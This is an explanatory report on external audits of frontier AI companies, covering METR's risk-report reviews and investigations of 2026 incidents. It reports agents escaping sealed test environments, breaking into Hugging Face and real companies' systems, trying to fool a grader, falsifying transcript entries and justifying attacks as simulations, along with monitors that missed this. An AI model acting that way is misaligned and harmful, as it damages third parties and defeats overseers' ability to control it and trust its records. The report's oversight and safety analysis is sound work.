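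Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the model without letting them download it. They might develop a test on a mock model and then send it to the company to run on the real one. The interface needs careful design, because certain combinations of results would let someone reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which companies can object to requests and someone else decides whether to allow them.

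Limits on the duration and volume of auditors' access make large-scale copying harder. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for scheming, it could read their internal chains of thought only for a set period and at a limited rate.

The auditor has secrets to protect too, such as its test questions. OpenAI therefore agrees not to retain evaluators' data where needed. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. The clean room's detailed logs conflict with this aim if the company can read them. A third party could hold the logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a technical solution with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

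Companies also need to know that evaluators will protect their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. An outside auditor also examined the security of METR's evaluation platform for its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 1 report assesses the design of controls on a particular date, so it is weaker evidence than a test of how they worked over several months.

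The last protection is publication review, in which the company reads a report before the auditor releases it. OpenAI checks for confidential information and factual errors, and its published contract excerpts require written approval before a report is released. The excerpts also classify the outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, as confidential. These terms protect the company's secrets, but they also let it withhold an embarrassing result.

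### What redaction does to a public conclusion

Suppose an auditor concludes that a company protects its weights well, and the company removes the paragraph about past break-ins before publication. A reader can't tell whether the paragraph described no break-ins or three. Even if the paragraph strongly supported the auditor's conclusion, the reader has lost the best reason to believe that conclusion. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment caused this problem.

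Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The company could publish a summary along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

A better, more detailed statement could explain that the company removed two pages about past break-ins because they describe security tools still in use, that the auditor read both pages, and that nothing in them weakens the conclusion. The reader would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to wonder whether the company removed the bad news. If the pages did weaken the conclusion, the auditor should say so or change the published conclusion to reflect them.

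If the company never showed the auditor the pages, both the auditor's conclusion and the public's grounds for accepting it are weaker. An internal auditor could then give only limited assurance, and Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditors did not examine and why, including any access the company refused. If the company has no good reason for refusing, they think the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

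A company with the right to approve publication could remove the statement about what it withheld. Before starting work, the auditor should therefore get a written agreement that the company may correct errors in this statement but may not delete it. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for disputes over whether a passage is really secret, until a standards body exists to settle them.

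## What have outside reviewers found in the companies' own risk assessments?

METR has carried out most of the published outside reviews of frontier developers' risk assessments. According to METR's *Updates*, between October 2025 and November 2026 it published a review of one set of experiments at OpenAI and five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also assessed the internal use of AI at four companies and measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR usually agreed with the companies about the size of the risk, even when it criticized their evidence.

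### OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test whether a malicious user could push the model past the danger thresholds in its safety framework. METR reviewed the method for biological, chemical and cyber risks and published a summary in October 2025.

OpenAI would consider a recommendation from the review only if it improved the tests, concerned catastrophic risk and could be put into practice within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini, then questioned the researchers.

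METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had carried out.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better performance out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes eight, whereas OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be a request that METR considered only partly met.

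METR had marked six of the recommendations as urgent, and OpenAI carried out five of them. In one, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a faulty ProtocolQA score could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and ran all the models again.

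The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share them or explain how it had set them, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept to them.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the summary. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft from its discussion of the thresholds, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR said its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost some of the evidence on the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met.

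### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the assessment would also hold for later models within certain limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR had never had so much access in an evaluation before.

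The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, one dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR again read an unredacted report, but this time it also had its own evidence, including early results from unreleased tests and a measurement of the model's time horizon, though it had not collected the time-horizon data for this purpose.

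METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but called for more analysis in places. According to PulseAugur, a news service whose summaries are written by a language model, METR's two main disagreements with Anthropic were concerns that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests and that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour.

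Reviewing both versions lets readers learn about mistakes that the company corrected after hearing the reviewer's criticisms. Publishing an opinion of only the corrected version would hide those mistakes from outsiders and make the first draft, and the staff who approved it, look better than they were.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model.

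METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because too few people had answered it and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. If a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether the model could replace a researcher and all 20 said no, up to about 14 per cent of the whole staff might still say yes, by the calculation used for dangerous requests. Even a much larger survey would record only opinions, and METR's earlier research had found that people have trouble judging how much AI helps them.

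Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In a small survey, a single answer can change the result, especially if the report's argument depends on nobody having said yes.

METR's other main criticism was of Anthropic's argument itself, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked how much a model might accelerate AI research before that point. An AI could make every researcher three times as fast without replacing any of them, and there would still be much less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrived.

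METR accepted the report's conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The lack of public reports is fairly weak evidence by itself, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. But customers were also using the model, and some of them would have had good reason to publicize it if the model had automated their research.

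METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. The review was probably useful for improving the next report, but it came too late to settle how much risk Anthropic's best model posed in May.

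### Four companies in one assessment

In November 2025, METR announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry (METR, 2025). This would avoid the problem of reports that cover only older models. For the first attempt, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the Frontier Risk Report in May.

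METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential details could be made public. METR then wrote the public report.

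The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR had more control over this report than over the gpt-oss summary, which needed OpenAI's approval.

METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment by running benchmarks, giving agents eight open-ended challenges, and studying incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately. One of the challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

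METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. It also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when they struggled with a hard task. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and outside testing had found gaps in them.

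METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer behaved much as METR's findings about hard tasks would suggest.

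A company could leave the project at any point before approving its confidential information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers will learn little from the report about whether one company monitors its agents better than another. METR disclosed these practices itself and stood by its conclusions.

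### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's next large assessment covered only Anthropic and examined the issue that METR had in May accused the company of overlooking. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might slow it down. It published the results on 5 November.

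According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the study at length, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys, figures on spending on AI agents, and data on how efficiently it trained models. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, although the most sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information.

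METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

It also made a narrower estimate from benchmark scores. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into an index, adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects the uncertainty in the trend, while METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also allows for what the index may fail to measure.

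The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. If a normal rise would have been 13 points, the ratio is only about 1.5. METR also thought its figure might be too low, for example because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

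METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

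Employees' estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, consistent with its criticism of the survey in May. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

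### Did METR and Anthropic disagree?

Anthropic's own statements about acceleration had been more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, a figure thezvi cites. That minimum does not rule out a doubling.

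The published figures also measure different things over different periods.

| Statement | What it compares | Most recent data | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Research with AI and the same research without it | July 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | Growth of the index before and after the acceleration | Before the newest internal models | 1.7 |
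| METR's benchmark estimate | Growth of the index before and after October 2025 | October 2026 | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | Current progress and progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026 | About 2 |

Anthropic's August statement and METR's conclusion could both be true. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2. The added help would then have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic was already using some AI during the earlier period. METR also thought its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, so this calculation doesn't settle the matter.

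The dates also explain some of the difference. The August report covered February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is, whereas METR's data included models that finished training in the following three months. Adding the newest models also raised the benchmark estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The confidence interval includes both figures, so the increase is not strong evidence that progress sped up again in the autumn.

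METR published a separate review of the August report's section on automated research, for which it read both the public and private versions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Neither the later data nor the different definitions can explain this disagreement, because it concerns what Anthropic told the public at the time.

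Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy can require an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the pace of AI progress doubles, so whether the pace has increased by a factor of 1.7 or 2 could determine whether Anthropic has to accept a review. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi.

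Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a less convincing one for hiding an overall measure of how much faster the company has become, unless that measure would reveal the method.

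METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the unpublished evidence they had seen, and Infobae notes that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure, so that evidence does not necessarily make a stronger case than the published evidence. A doubling seems to be METR's best estimate, with a benchmark argument that outsiders can check only in outline.

### Ratings based on public documents

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies mainly on what companies publish or choose to disclose. The institute doesn't need a company's permission to grade it, so it can cover more companies than METR has and compare them by name. It found that several companies weakened their promises to pause development. Readers can check this by comparing the old and new policies, but they can't check most of METR's evidence on acceleration.

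Such a rating depends on how much a company discloses as well as on what it does. A company that scores zero for internal audit may have no internal auditors, or it may never have mentioned them. A rater might also give Anthropic credit for publishing a long risk report in August without being able to tell that the report understated the acceleration. METR could make that judgement because it had the private version and other internal data.

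Unreleased models cause a similar problem. thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could still support a case that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that its unreleased models undermine that case. A public rating would have had to wait for those models to come out, and by then Anthropic might have been using their successors.

Outsiders can also test public models without the developer's help. METR has done this with the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. A company can't withdraw from such tests halfway through, but the tests don't show how it uses AI internally.

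The two approaches are most useful together. A public rater can identify a company that has published no risk report, and someone with inside access can then find out whether the company has assessed the risk at all. If the company refuses access, the rater can publish that too.

### One main reviewer and a few willing companies

All five of METR's published reviews of company risk reports concern Anthropic, so the public knows more about the faults in Anthropic's reports than in any other company's. This is largely because Anthropic wrote the reports and let METR examine them. The reviews are not evidence that Anthropic's assessments are worse than Google's or Meta's, and other companies' reasoning might not hold up as well under the same scrutiny.

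METR has worked with more developers than these reviews suggest. METR's *Featured Research* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. All five took part voluntarily. Companies that expect embarrassing results have more reason to stay away, so the published cases may make the industry look better than it is. They could also make it look worse if the companies that invite reviewers have the most advanced and dangerous models.

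Relying on one reviewer creates a different problem, because an error in its measurements could affect several reviews and make their agreement falsely reassuring. METR used its own evaluations to accept Anthropic's conclusion in May, and its time-horizon measurements were part of the evidence in March. In the gpt-oss case, other outside reviewers also made recommendations, which reduces this risk.

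The absence of a catastrophe also doesn't show that METR was right to call the risks very low. If a model had carried a one-in-20 risk of catastrophe, there would still have been a 95 per cent chance that none occurred. A better check would be to give a second team the same confidential evidence and have it write down its conclusions before seeing METR's. The acceleration study would be a good place to start, because METR's own researchers could not agree on what the evidence meant.

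## How should serious AI incidents be investigated?

An incident investigation starts after a failure has happened, whereas a risk review estimates how likely one is. The investigator knows that at least one safeguard failed, unlike an auditor on a scheduled audit, who samples the safeguards and may find nothing wrong. The investigator has to find out which safeguards failed and why before the evidence disappears. Computers delete old logs automatically, and staff rushing to repair the damage may erase traces of how it happened.

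Investigators also have to look past the immediate cause. If an agent reaches the internet through a connection an engineer left open and attacks systems it finds there, investigators should ask what in the model's training led it to do so, why no monitor stopped it, and why managers let the test run without one. In aviation and health care, formal reporting systems collect data on accidents and near misses. Investigators can use such data to review single cases and to find patterns across many, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains.

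### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a procedure for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The steps are roughly these:

1. The company logs incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users.
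2. It selects the most serious ones for a deeper investigation.
3. Investigators establish what happened. They ask which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.
4. Investigators trace the causes. They ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with its origins.
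5. Independent researchers lead the investigation or at least review it in depth.

A log of incidents helps because any single one can look like a fluke. METR had already documented 44 in its Frontier Risk Report. But outsiders can't ask for an investigation of an incident they don't know about. In September, Reuters noted in *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

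For the fourth step, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also train a model without parts of that data to see whether it behaves differently. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

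### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments, without access to the internet or each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives most of the dates below.

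| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages on an internal software service, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service crash, and staff discover that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations after repairs |
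| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

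Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack was probably on 27 June, when staff traced the alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. But in late May, an internal team had seen agents using such a board. An internal auditor would want to know why that observation never reached the people who could have stopped the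 tests.

### Who examined what

OpenAI investigated the whole incident. It said that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of what the models had done. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

METR and Redwood Research conducted one joint investigation of how the agents behaved and reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

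OpenAI planned for the three investigators to spend two days at its offices and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. When the investigators pointed out such gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually spent six days there and had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

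The investigation covered only part of what METR had proposed the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI.

| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions | In scope |
| Find out whether they would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Out of scope |
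| Judge whether the company's fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Run all the models involved | Investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Interview staff | Investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth |

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This contained a dangerous model and preserved it as evidence, but prevented anyone from testing whether the model would do the same thing again. A compromise would be to unlock it for supervised experiments on a computer with no outside connections.

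### Where the accounts agree

Both reports attribute the attack to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. Both reports say the agents cooperated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face to do better on their test. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be, because the outside investigators relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on their findings in its own report.

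The two accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents inferred that the site might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test was marked. Many of the agents had tasks they believed were impossible, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated marker to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check OpenAI had not set up.

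The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were mainly trying to find the answers, OpenAI could protect future tests by hiding them better. If they were trying to fool the grader, OpenAI would need to remove the impossible tasks and stop rewarding models for tricking human or automated graders.

### Evidence that the agents could alter

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control over the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents'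 behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, it described an agent's act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying but were not confident they would have noticed one. Having another developer's model analyse the same transcripts would be a useful check, since it would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

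In August, the investigators still did not know why many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or how OpenAI had handled the earlier alerts. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its response to such incidents, so the only people examining management's part in the failure worked for the company.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a US federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony after serious incidents. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

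### Anthropic's four accidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked the connection carefully enough. Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

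The models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems, while insisting in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's systems, then realised they were real and stopped.

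Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for outside investigators at METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but the environment gave it no way to do so.

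A similar accident happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Evaluations need auditing too

Cyber evaluations are hazardous because the evaluators switch off safeguards, tell the model to attack something, and repeat the test thousands of times, which makes even rare behaviour likely to appear. Yet companies had treated evaluations as a way to find dangers in models, and had overlooked the dangers of running them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

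Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with new requirements, which an auditor could use as criteria:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to get out of the environment under close human supervision, so that evaluators can find the weak points.
- The task is possible, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish.
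- The instructions state which systems the model may touch. They tell it "You should not access the internet" instead of assuring it that it can't.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

An internal auditor could sample recent evaluations, ask for proof of each check, and deliberately open a harmless connection to see whether anyone notices before the test begins. Outside evaluators need the same scrutiny. METR's (2026) initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties, but an evaluator that checks only itself has the same conflict of interest as a developer. The contract should also specify who verifies the environment, since Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed the other had done it.

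### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In July, Anthropic judged that its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It believed the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. Six weeks later, it conceded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

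Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs, but did not become more common as training went on. Its earlier experiment offers a partial explanation for the recklessness. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on, and in later simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not gone as far before that training. This shows that faulty training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5.

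METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents for an initial, extendable term of eight weeks. Anthropic promised access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms allow a broader investigation than METR had at OpenAI. By 23 November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its publications.

### Alignment failure or security negligence?

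Many AI safety researchers see the 2026 incidents as an alignment problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Many security practitioners instead blame poor precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and the warning signs its staff missed.

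An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology takes a position between the two. It treats the incidents as primarily a security problem and argues that known methods of AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it also argues that decades-old security practices are unlikely to be enough for more capable agents, and recommends putting additional money into control before alignment.

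An investigator's view of the cause affects where they look and what would satisfy them.

| | If security failed | If alignment failed |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence to examine | Network settings, access records and ignored alerts | Training tasks, rewards and the model's reasoning |
| People to interview | On-call staff, security managers and outside evaluators | Researchers who trained and tested the model |
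| Useful experiment | Rebuild the environment with the missing safeguards and see whether they contain the agents | Rerun the model with different evidence or instructions and see whether it still attacks |
| Convincing repair | A sealed environment and a monitor that stops bad runs | A retrained model that stops by itself when it reaches a real system |

The evidence partly supports both explanations. In May, OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around restrictions while working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, so cyber tests alone can't explain the behaviour. But OpenAI's staff had several warnings and could have stopped the tests without understanding why the models behaved as they did. At Anthropic, properly sealed environments would have prevented the attacks, but the models that got out did not all behave alike. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment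 had failed as much as security.

The two sides disagree most about whether safeguards outside the model can keep up as agents improve, and the evidence is again mixed. OpenAI says its product guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but that another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Investigators could run the transcripts of every serious incident through the company's current monitors and publish how many they miss.

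## Can auditors be independent of the companies that let them in?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). But OpenAI gave the investigators access, chose the first transcripts they read and provided computing credits for the analysis. An auditor that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access, future jobs or permission to publish.

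### How an honest auditor can go wrong

A company that pays its auditors can bias what the public reads even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five evaluators estimate the chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon, and their estimates are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 per cent. If the company rehires only the two with the lowest estimates, the average falls from 5 to 3 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The other three may then start resolving uncertain judgements in the company's favour.

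Access can have the same effect without any payment, because an evaluator shut out of the next model has much less to publish. If the company argues that some of a model's dangerous answers contain only textbook material, an evaluator who hopes to test the next model may be more willing to agree. The company can also limit what an evaluator finds by allowing little time for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

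People who move between developers and evaluators bring other conflicts of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and that an assessor may later take a job at a company they assessed. Someone who helped write a company's safety tests may also share its assumptions and so not question them.

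A company that controls publication can remove findings, and auditors may leave out of the draft anything they expect the company to dispute. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but there seems to be less reason for a communications team to have a say in its safety findings.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

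The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

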